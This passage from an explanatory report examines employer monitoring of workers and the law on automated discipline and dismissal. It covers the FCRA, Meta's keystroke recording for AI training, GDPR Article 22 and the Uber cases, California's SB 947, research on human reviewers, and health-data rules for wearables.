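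*Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that Arianna Anaya, a college writing teacher interviewed by the Associated Press, discovered that an administrator was reading her students' essays and her comments on them. The essays often dealt with abuse, eating disorders and family trauma. A colleague criticised the casual tone of her comments, and a few months later the college did not renew her contract, though she doesn't know exactly why. Earlier notice would have let her choose her words knowing that an administrator might read them.

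Lannie Duong, the pharmacist whose employer timed her appointments, did know about the monitoring. She objected and tried to organise a union with other pharmacists, but too few colleagues spoke up. She says her employer dismissed her after she took medical leave. Both accounts give only the worker's side, but Duong's problem was not a lack of information about what her employer measured.

It can be difficult for workers to find out whether they are being monitored, even if they ask. Microsoft Office and Zoom include features that can track productivity, and a worker usually can't tell whether her employer has turned them on. Her manager may not know either. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that many employers use such tools openly and involve employee boards in reviewing them, while others rank and score people without telling them.

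### Data brokers and the Fair Credit Reporting Act

A worker who accepts monitoring in one job might reconsider if she knew that later employers could buy the data. There is more evidence that such sales could happen than that they are common. Nguyen told Feiner that workplaces have incentives to gather, sell and resell this data, and that her team wants to keep investigating.

The main American law on this kind of sale is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress passed to regulate companies that compile files on people. The Act also covers employment. Employers must generally follow it when they decide on hiring, promotion, reassignment or retention using a report from a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. The employer needs the worker's permission to obtain the report and, with some exceptions, must give her a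 copy before acting against her. She can dispute errors, and the reporting company must investigate.

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explained how the Act could apply to monitoring software. Its *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* discussed worker scores and gave the example of an app that rates drivers. The Act could cover the app's developer if it calculated the ratings with data from sources other than the employer receiving them, such as the developer's other customers.

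On that reading, the hypothetical warehouse's vendor would probably fall outside the Act if it only divided the employer's own scans by hours worked. It might be covered if it built the score using data on workers at other warehouses. Coverage would be clearer if the vendor sold the score to another company deciding whether to hire her.

The permission requirement would protect her only a little, because an employer can generally reject an applicant who withholds permission. Her right to see and dispute the report could be more useful. The Act covers incomplete as well as inaccurate information, so she could argue that a score is incomplete if it doesn't account for a jammed conveyor.

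The CFPB withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it was reducing its enforcement and would issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The guidance had never been binding, and withdrawing it did not change the Act, which state authorities, the Federal Trade Commission and private plaintiffs can also enforce.

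Courts may have to decide how far the Fair Credit Reporting Act reaches. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold, an AI hiring platform, alleging that it secretly scored candidates from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). They argue that the scores are consumer reports under the Act. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports Eightfold's reply that the Act does not apply to software that analyses information for an employer's internal use. Vendors of monitoring software could make the same argument about scores for existing staff.

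### Recording staff to train AI

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it was installing software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Roytburg (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the company wanted the data to train AI agents. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth envisioned in an internal memo agents that would "primarily do the work" while people directed and checked them. Staff were therefore helping to build systems that might take over much of their work.

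Meta employees were better placed than most workers to benefit from notice. They knew what the software recorded and why, and many presumably had skills that other companies wanted. But they could not opt out at first, according to EMARKETER's *Meta turns employee behavioral data into a competitive AI resource*. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that by early June Meta had agreed to let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

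Notice and protest had won a modest concession within about six weeks, but a security failure had a larger effect. Later in June, Meta paused the whole programme after employees' data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026).

Pausing recording does not undo earlier uses of the data. If a company has already trained a model on an employee's keystrokes and later grants her an exemption, it cannot easily remove what the model learned from them. In the EU, Meta would have needed a legal basis for the training itself. A German company with a works council would also have needed the council's agreement.

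Employees also had to trust the company about how it would later use their data. A Meta spokesperson said the data was only for AI training and not for performance reviews, according to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*. *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* (Mion, 2026) reports that 26 employees sued Meta in July, alleging that it had used AI systems and keystroke monitoring to target people on medical or parental leave for layoffs. The allegations are unproven, and the monitoring they describe may be separate from the AI training programme. But employees cannot easily check whether the company has kept such a promise, because it controls the relevant records.

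A federal judge indicated that he would not immediately block most of Meta's allegedly AI-targeted layoffs, according to Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*. He said he would look more closely at four employees on work visas, who might suffer irreparable harm. Workers whose right to stay in a country depends on their job also have the least freedom to leave an employer over its monitoring.

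## Whether human review checks automated discipline and dismissal

The employees suing Meta knew that it recorded their keystrokes, and they are challenging how it chose whom to dismiss. Notice and consent do little to protect workers from such decisions. Legislators have mostly responded by requiring human review. How far that protects a worker depends on when the law requires a review, what the reviewer must do, and how often reviewers notice mistakes.

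### How lawful data can produce a wrong score

As the warehouse's pace score shows, accurate data can still produce a misleading result. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to rate drivers' safety. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some drivers wrongly lost bonuses. A rule about what cameras may record would not have prevented this, because the cameras filmed real events and the mistake was in blaming the driver for them.

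Sometimes staff can see that the system is wrong but can't stop it. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) recounts the case of a Mr Diallo. His manager was laid off without renewing Mr Diallo's contract in the company's new computer system. The system treated him as dismissed, cancelled his entry pass and locked him out of his accounts, and security staff escorted him from the building. His new manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and he lost three weeks' pay.

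A worker can't contest a score if nobody will tell her how the software produced it. Her manager may not know either, because vendors often treat their formulas as trade secrets.

It is unclear how often employers leave discipline and dismissal decisions to software. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, cites a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers said they used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers, or about 12% of all those surveyed, said they let it make final decisions without human input. But ResumeBuilder is a commercial site for job seekers, and some managers may have counted asking a chatbot for advice as using AI.

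### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set out three conditions for this right to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal meets the last condition. A written warning might meet it if it brings the worker closer to dismissal, but a reminder to speed up probably wouldn't.

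The court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an employer can break it even if the worker never objects. The exceptions are when the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when she has given explicit consent. Few employers could use these exceptions to dismiss staff, because they would struggle to argue that software must decide alone when a manager could decide instead, and regulators rarely accept workers' consent as valid. An employer that relied on the contract or on consent would still have to let the worker give her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

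A worker subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that providing a formula alone is not enough. The organisation must explain clearly how it used the person's data to reach the result. If it claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the person's right to the information against the organisation's interest in secrecy.

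An employer can avoid all these duties if a person makes the decision. To prevent sham reviews, guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome and to consider all the relevant data. But a worker usually can't tell whether her reviewer met these requirements.

The United Kingdom has loosened its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets an organisation make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as it tells the person affected, lets them contest the result and provides human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British employer can therefore often discipline or dismiss someone automatically and provide human review only afterwards, on request, although a dismissed employee may still have a claim for unfair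 dismissal.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman known as OQ was refused credit after a lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, so she asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal what information went into the calculation or how it was weighted. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

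According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a score plays a "determining role" in this way, calculating it is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it lacked the information.

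A worker could use this reasoning against a score that managers nearly always follow. If a warehouse dismissed 98 of the 100 people whose pace fell below a threshold, she could argue that the dismissals were automated decisions that managers had only passed on. To make that argument, she would need to know how often managers departed from the score, and the employer holds those records.

It is unclear how far the ruling extends to employers. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and it was concerned that neither SCHUFA nor the bank would be held responsible. An employer that calculates a score and then acts on it is responsible for both steps. A court could find the ruling unnecessary in that case, or it could hold that a score that determines the outcome is a decision, whoever calculates it. The worker has an easier argument if the score comes from an outside company that rates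 people for many employers.

### What Uber's reviewers did

Courts have examined human review at work most fully in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Four drivers, three based in Britain and one in Portugal, challenged the company after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud, and asked for the data and reasoning behind the decisions.

Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and two of its employees had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

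The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts that the drivers had lost their income without anyone at Uber speaking to them or hearing their side. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account. The court held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", a finding that the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court also highlights.

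The lower court accepted Uber's description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the people involved had influenced the outcome. Two signatures can show that two employees approved a decision, but not what either of them examined.

The drivers won less than some accounts suggest. They had sued for information, so the court ordered Uber to disclose the data behind the closures and did not rule on whether the drivers had committed fraud. It found that Uber had wrongly refused three of the four requests, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Eurofound records that Uber did not fully comply and that a court later ordered it to pay €584,000.

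In two linked cases, other British drivers sought data from Uber and its competitor Ola. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (2023) reports that the automated decisions across the three cases included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring their probability of fraud. Article 22 can therefore apply before a driver is dismissed. Being given fewer rides may reduce a driver's income as much as being suspended.

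In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over driver suspensions and removals that had no human involvement. It found that Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The case began in 2020 with a complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

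Uber disputes the finding and plans to appeal. The company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that software had never made the final decision to remove a driver permanently, as Sterling (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The appeal may settle the factual dispute over permanent removals. Uber's defence is weaker on temporary suspensions, because a driver who cannot work for several days loses those earnings even if a person later restores her account.

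### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, removes much of the uncertainty about the word "solely" for people who work through apps. It requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or to end the contract. It also gives workers rights over decisions that software only supports, so a platform cannot avoid those rights by adding a brief human review.

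If a platform suspends a courier, it must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can discuss the decision with a contact person authorized to explain it. If she asks for a review, the platform must send a written reply with precise reasons within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or compensate her.

The directive also requires that reviewers have the training and authority to override the software, and it bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. A team like Uber's in Kraków would then have to show how it used its authority to override the software, although the directive doesn't set a minimum review time for each case.

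Platforms also may not process data about a worker's private conversations or emotional state, collect data while she is not working or offering to work, or use her data to predict whether she will join a union. These rules protect self-employed people as well as employees.

The main limit of these duties is that they apply only to digital labour platforms, which are companies that use automated systems to organise work that customers request online. The hypothetical warehouse worker's employer could use the same kind of software as a delivery app without owing her any of these duties.

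EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. If a government missed the deadline, a courier in that country generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private platform. But she can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with it, and she can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies without national legislation.

### The AI Act's duties for employers

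The EU's AI Act extends beyond platforms. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to monitor and evaluate workers, allocate tasks according to their behaviour or traits, or decide on promotion and dismissal. Vendors will have to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stay alert to the risk of trusting them too much. Employers will have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, keep the systems' logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using them.

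A worker will also be able to ask her employer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. Unlike Article 22, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help someone whose manager relied heavily on a score but made the final decision.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, an employee outside the platform economy has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

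### What California's SB 947 requires

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, regulates automated discipline and dismissal directly. Before Governor Newsom signed it, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) described it as the first such law in the United States. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, sets duties according to how much an employer relies on an automated decision system:

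- An employer may not rely solely on the system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
- An employer that relied primarily on the system must also give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her the decision. The notice must state that the system was the primary basis, that a person corroborated its output, and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a description of her own data that the system used.
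- If the system played a smaller part, the employer owes none of these duties.

The Act doesn't define "primarily". The employer is the first to judge whether a score was primary or secondary, and if it decides the score was secondary, the employee gets no notice and may never learn that there was a score.

The rule on the burden of proof partly makes up for this. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The employer will therefore want to record the reasons for its decisions, but this may not improve the reviews. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about the records that organisations keep to account for their algorithms, and found some evidence that staff resisted the practices imposed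 on them. They argue that people adapt their work to such record-keeping and may try to evade it. For example, a manager could learn what to write on a review form without examining the score more carefully.

The rule also seems to contain a drafting error. It applies once someone shows that the employer used a system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", whereas the rest of the Act refers to disciplinary or termination decisions. "Deactivation" appears to be left over from drafts that covered app workers. An employer could argue that the burden of proof does not shift when it dismisses someone, although the sentence that uses "deactivation" later mentions termination, and a court might well read the two words together.

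The corroboration requirement may also be weaker than it sounds. The reviewer can use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files or witness interviews, but also the same data the system used to produce its output. A warehouse supervisor might therefore corroborate a pace score by confirming that the scanner recorded 630 scans in seven hours. This would verify the arithmetic but miss the jammed conveyor that slowed the worker. A careful supervisor could reject the score as incomplete, but the Act doesn't require her to ask the worker what happened.

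The Act may not cover the pace score. It covers scores derived from "data analytics" but excludes calculators and databases, and an employer could argue that dividing scans by hours is only a calculation.

The Act does not apply to workers under a collective agreement that explicitly waives it, sets their pay and conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". This lets a union negotiate a procedure that suits the workplace, perhaps with an arbitrator who can reinstate dismissed workers. But the Act doesn't specify how strong that protection must be, so a weak union could accept less than the law would have given its members. Local governments told the Senate committee that the phrase about algorithmic management could bring essential hospital systems into collective bargaining.

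### What legislators removed

SB 947 replaced SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025) contains the vetoed text, and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) tracks the later bill through its drafts.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in March 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
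| Notice before use | At least 30 days before a new system starts | None | None |
| When a person must review | The employer relies primarily on the output | The system assists the decision in any way | The employer relies primarily on the output |
| What the reviewer must do | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, possibly from the same data |
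| What the worker can obtain | A copy of 12 months of her data | The same, plus the system's output, the supporting evidence, the vendor's name and any impact assessments | A description of her data |
| Customer ratings | Not allowed as the only or primary input | Not allowed as the only or primary input | No specific limit |

Newsom objected to SB 7's limit on customer ratings because ratings could help employers reward good staff. He also wanted to see how the state's new privacy regulations on automated decisions worked before adding another law.

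CalChamber's coalition objected that the March draft of SB 947 would require a full investigation whether software informed 1% or 99% of a decision. This was reasonable, since a manager who dismisses someone for a theft seen by three witnesses shouldn't have to investigate a productivity dashboard she also read. Legislators addressed the objection by restoring the word "primarily", but they also dropped the independent investigation for cases in which a software score decides the outcome, though the objection didn't require this.

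Removing independent contractors from coverage had a larger effect, because Uber and Lyft drivers are among the workers most exposed to automated dismissal, and the Act does not cover them as long as they are contractors. The companies argued that drivers already had appeal procedures under Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that treats them as contractors, and could negotiate over deactivations under a 2025 law on drivers' unions.

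Replacing a copy of the data with a description makes a score harder to challenge. A description might tell the warehouse worker only that the system used her scan times, without listing them. She can still request the data under California's privacy statute if her employer is large enough to be covered.

The final Act is stronger than SB 7 in two respects: it expressly forbids employers to use an output that the reviewer has found to be wrong, and it shifts the burden of proof.

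### An example: a call-centre score

Suppose a call centre uses software to score each call from 0 to 100 for tone, speed and adherence to the script, and expects agents to average 70. One agent averages 61 over three months, partly because she speaks slowly to customers who are hard of hearing, and the call centre dismisses her.

| Role of the score | SB 947, from July 2027 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
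|---|---|---|
| **Sole ground.** The system sends the dismissal letter automatically. | Unlawful. | Unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, which is unlikely. |
| **Primary ground.** A manager looks at the score and dismisses her because of it. | Lawful if a person corroborates the decision and she receives the notice. Listening to her calls would count, and checking the transcripts that the software used might be enough. | It depends on the review. If the manager listened to calls, heard her explanation and was free to keep her, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. If managers almost always follow the score, she can argue that the review was symbolic or that the score was itself the decision. |
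| **Minor ground.** A manager dismisses her for repeatedly missing shifts and mentions the score in the letter. | No review or notice is necessary. If there is a dispute, the company may have to prove that the score was not the primary ground. | Article 22 does not apply. She can still request her data and ask the company to correct errors. |

A company can easily move from the first row to the second by giving a manager ten minutes with each case. How well this protects the agent depends on what the manager does with that time. The score breakdown shows only that her speed is low, but a manager who plays a few of the calls will probably hear why she speaks slowly.

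Even a good human review of an automated score may not save a worker's job in California, where her employer could generally dismiss her without relying on the score or giving any other reason. In most EU countries, the employer would need a valid ground for dismissal, so discrediting the score could defeat its case.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Laws on human review assume that a reviewer has a good chance of recognising a wrong score. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly in hiring, public services and medicine, since employers rarely let anyone experiment with real dismissals.

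Reviewers may pay less attention as the software gets better. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the management scholar Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each, and gave some of them recommendations from AI systems of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and accepted its recommendations more readily. An employer that improves its software may therefore make human reviewers less likely to catch the remaining errors.

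People also tend to follow biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations. Participants who worked without AI, or with an unbiased simulated AI, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Most participants were not recruiters, and they had nothing at stake. But the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

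The experiment closest to a dismissal decision gave a more reassuring result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that could contradict it. They did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, and a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants confirmed this. The finding casts doubt on the idea that people trust software more than other advice. But people may defer too much to both, so it doesn't show that they catch the software's errors.

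Evidence from real decisions suggests that reviewers need information beyond the system's score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had taken the call themselves and could look up the family's records.

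The hotline staff could compare the score with information from other sources. A warehouse supervisor who saw the conveyor jam can do the same, and so can a call-centre manager who listens to the calls. An analyst in another country who sees only the scans and the score has little basis for disagreeing with either. This is a reason to require reviewers to hear from the worker and to look beyond the system's own data. Uber's team apparently failed to hear from the worker, and the enacted version of SB 947 does not require reviewers to look beyond the system's data.

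Reviewers also have an incentive to approve the software's decisions. A reviewer with 100 cases a day has a few minutes for each. If she overrides the software and the worker is later found to have committed fraud, her manager may blame her, but if she approves a mistaken decision, probably nobody will notice. The Platform Work Directive's protection for reviewers partly addresses this problem but does not limit their workload.

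Defenders of automated scores can point out that managers also make mistakes without software. A supervisor may favour friends or punish someone for complaining, and a consistent score could expose that. So besides showing that reviewers miss errors, researchers would need to compare dismissals decided with and without a score, and such evidence is scarce.

Employers could measure how well their reviewers perform by adding cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scanners. The share of scores that reviewers reject is a poor measure, because a team that approves 95% of them may be checking an accurate system or not checking at all. Neither Article 22 nor SB 947 requires employers to run this kind of test. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by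 Ben Green, examines 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Green proposes requiring public agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they use an algorithm. If the same rule applied to employers, the call centre would have to show that its managers can recognise a wrong score before it used scores to dismiss anyone.

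## Whether wearables and emotion detection need their own rules

Some reformers want special rules for wearables and for emotion recognition, which is software that infers a person's emotional state, because the results are hard to check. A call-centre manager who doubts a worker's score can listen to the calls behind it. If a wristband indicates that a worker is stressed, her manager has nothing similar to check, and the worker may not know why her pulse rose either. Employers reply that such rules could also stop them from using devices that prevent heatstroke or keep tired drivers awake.

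### What wearables measure and infer

A wearable measures only a few things directly. On the wrist, an optical sensor detects the pulse by shining light into the skin, and electrodes detect sweat by measuring how well the skin conducts electricity. Other devices record movement, location or electrical activity in the brain. Most of what an employer sees on a dashboard is an estimate that software makes from these signals.

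| Output | What the device typically records | What the software infers |
|---|---|---|
| Heat strain | Pulse, skin temperature, movement | Core body temperature or a level of risk |
| Fatigue | Sleep, eyelid movements or brain waves | How likely the worker is to lose alertness |
| Posture | The angle and speed of the back or arms | Whether a lift may cause injury |
| Location | Satellite or Bluetooth signals | Where the worker is and who is nearby |
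| Attention or emotion | Brain waves, eye movements, pulse, sweat | Whether the worker is concentrating, calm or stressed |

Employers can already buy all of these. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) describes SmartCap, a headband from the mining supplier Wenco that estimates fatigue from brain waves. Wenco markets it as a way to warn the wearer, but the customer owns the data and can monitor it in real time. Emotiv, which makes similar hardware, tells employers that understanding a worker's "true mental and cognitive state" is the key to a better return on investment.

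### Whether warnings prevent harm

Heat gives employers a good reason to monitor workers' bodies. *Temperature, Workplace Safety, and Labor Market Inequality* (Park, Pankratz and Behrer, 2021) estimates from Californian injury records that injuries were 5% to 7% more likely on days of 85 to 90°F (about 29 to 32°C) than on days in the 60s, and 10% to 15% more likely above 100°F (38°C). The extra injuries included heatstroke, falls and accidents with machinery, so workers may be losing concentration before they realise they are overheating.

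A wristband has to estimate core temperature from outside the body. Buller and colleagues (2013) developed a formula that does this from a series of heart rate readings. In a test on 83 people, 95% of the estimates were within 0.63°C of the measured temperature. American industrial hygiene guidelines limit core temperature to 38.5°C for workers who are used to heat and 38°C for those who are not. The error can exceed the gap between those limits, so a wristband will miss some workers in danger and interrupt others who are fine.

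Few trials have tested whether such warnings prevent heat illness. The evidence for ordinary precautions is better. McCarthy and colleagues (2019) followed 604 outdoor municipal workers in Texas over nine years, during which their employer introduced training, gradual adjustment to heat and medical checks. Heat illness fell substantially. The study can't show which measure helped most, but it suggests that employers can do a lot to prevent heat illness without continuously tracking workers' pulses.

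The evidence for fatigue warnings is stronger, although it comes from cameras in truck cabs rather than wearables. Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) studied a system that detects closing eyelids. Fatigue events were 66% lower when the system sounded an alarm in the cab than when it recorded silently, and 95% lower when it also alerted the company. However, the researchers did not assign the alarms at random, one of them worked for the manufacturer, and they counted events that the system detected rather than crashes.

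Devices can also change how people lift. In a small Swedish experiment by Lind and colleagues (2020), warehouse order pickers spent less time in awkward postures when sensors made their clothing vibrate. The experiment was too short to show whether this would reduce back injuries.

A posture or heat alarm can help the wearer without alerting anyone else. Privacy is harder to protect with fatigue alarms, because the ones in trucks worked best when the employer was alerted too. A tired driver paid by the mile may decide to carry on, but a dispatcher can order the driver to stop.

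### What the same signals can reveal

Signals that warn of danger can also reveal illness. Mishra and colleagues (2020) examined smartwatch data from 32 people who had caught Covid-19 and found changes in heart rate, sleep or daily steps in 26 of them. They knew when symptoms began for 25 of those people, and the watch data had changed by then in 22 cases. An employer with the same data might suspect a worker was ill before the worker did.

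EEOC's *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws* (2024), a fact sheet from the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, gives examples of how employers could misuse data from wearables. An employer might infer from a worker's heart rate, fatigue and temperature that she is pregnant and put her on unpaid leave. It might predict menopause from a worker's pulse and skin temperature and refuse to promote her, or dismiss someone for a high heart rate caused by a heart condition.

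The fact sheet also warns against relying on devices that are less accurate for people with dark skin. The evidence that wrist-worn pulse sensors have this problem is mixed. Bent and colleagues (2020) tested six devices on 53 people and found no significant difference in accuracy by skin tone. But errors were on average 30% larger during activity than at rest, which is a problem for anyone who does manual work.

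Fatigue monitoring also gives employers a reason to collect data on workers at home, since tiredness depends heavily on sleep. A band worn overnight reveals when a worker went to bed and how well she slept. Location data can reveal just as much. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer tracks a worker during a lunch break, learns that the worker took a parent to a dialysis centre, and starts asking about the visit.

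### Why US health law leaves gaps

The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects less medical information than many people assume. It binds health plans, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. The federal health department's *Employers and Health Information in the Workplace* explains that the rule mostly does not apply to employers and does not protect employment records, even when they contain health information.

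HIPAA therefore protects a pulse reading that a hospital takes from a patient, but not the same reading that a warehouse takes from a worker's wristband. It covers a wellness programme that is part of a company's group health plan but not one that the company runs directly because, as HHS notes, the rules do not apply to employers acting as employers.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to employers with at least 15 employees. They may require a medical examination or ask about disabilities only when this is "job-related and consistent with business necessity" or when an exception applies. This limit protects all employees, including those without a disability.

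Whether the Americans with Disabilities Act covers a wristband depends on what counts as a medical examination. The EEOC's definition, which Corada's *What is a "medical examination"?* reproduces, is a test that seeks information about someone's health or impairments and is usually given in a medical setting or by a health professional. A warehouse is not a medical setting, but under the agency's 2000 enforcement guidance it also matters whether a test measures how well someone does a task or how her body responds to it. The guidance says that measuring heart rate, for example, could make a fitness test medical. On that approach, counting the items a worker scans is not a medical examination, but recording her pulse while she scans them may well be.

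An employer can usually show business necessity only with evidence about a particular person, such as a crane operator who has fainted at work. That makes it hard to justify giving wristbands to a whole workforce. The ADA has exceptions for examinations that federal safety rules require, for some public safety jobs such as firefighting, and for voluntary health programmes. In the EEOC's example, a watch that collects a worker's vital signs and data on his gait does not qualify as part of a voluntary programme because his employer requires him to wear it.

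Even when an employer is allowed to collect medical data, it must keep the data confidential and separate from ordinary personnel files. It may also have to excuse a worker from wearing a device because of disability, pregnancy or religion.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is narrower. With few exceptions, it prohibits employers from acquiring workers' genetic information, which includes genetic test results and family medical history but not pulse readings. The Act would matter in the dialysis example because the employer's questions could reveal a parent's illness. It could also matter if a wristband's set-up form included a question about heart disease in the family.

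The EEOC issued its wearables fact sheet on 19 December 2024. The agency had removed it from its website by February 2025, after the change of administration, according to Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) found in March 2026 that the agency's main AI pages were still missing, but did not mention checking for the fact sheet. The fact sheet never had the force of law, and both statutes still apply. But its removal left employers and workers with less guidance on questions that courts have rarely addressed.

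State law fills some of the gaps. In *EEOC Fact Sheet on Wearable Technologies Indicates Growing Concern over Employee Monitoring*, Argento, Kelley and O'Brien count almost 20 states that regulate location tracking. Illinois has long restricted how companies collect fingerprints and face scans. Argento, Kelley and O'Brien also point out that a wearable can record people other than the wearer. Smart glasses could record conversations in violation of eavesdropping laws or film a colleague changing. The health-information statute that Ajunwa and colleagues proposed in 2017 would have protected most of the data HIPAA leaves out.

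### Article 9 of the GDPR and the Serco Leisure order

European law protects health data whoever holds it. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from using it, along with other sensitive data, unless one of ten exceptions applies. An employer also needs a legal ground under Article 6. Under the regulation's preamble, health data includes information about a person's "physiological or biomedical state", so an employer needs an exception to use a worker's pulse as well as her diagnosis. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also protects data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A worker could rely on that ruling if her employer inferred a pregnancy from her heart rate.

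As elsewhere in the GDPR, employers can rarely rely on workers' consent, but two other exceptions are more useful. One covers duties and rights under employment law, which can include safety duties, if national law or a collective agreement provides safeguards. The other covers occupational medicine, but someone with a duty of professional secrecy must handle the data. In a 2017 opinion, European regulators concluded that employers may not see health data from fitness trackers they give to staff. They added that the processing would still be unlawful if an outside company collected the data and gave the employer only group totals.

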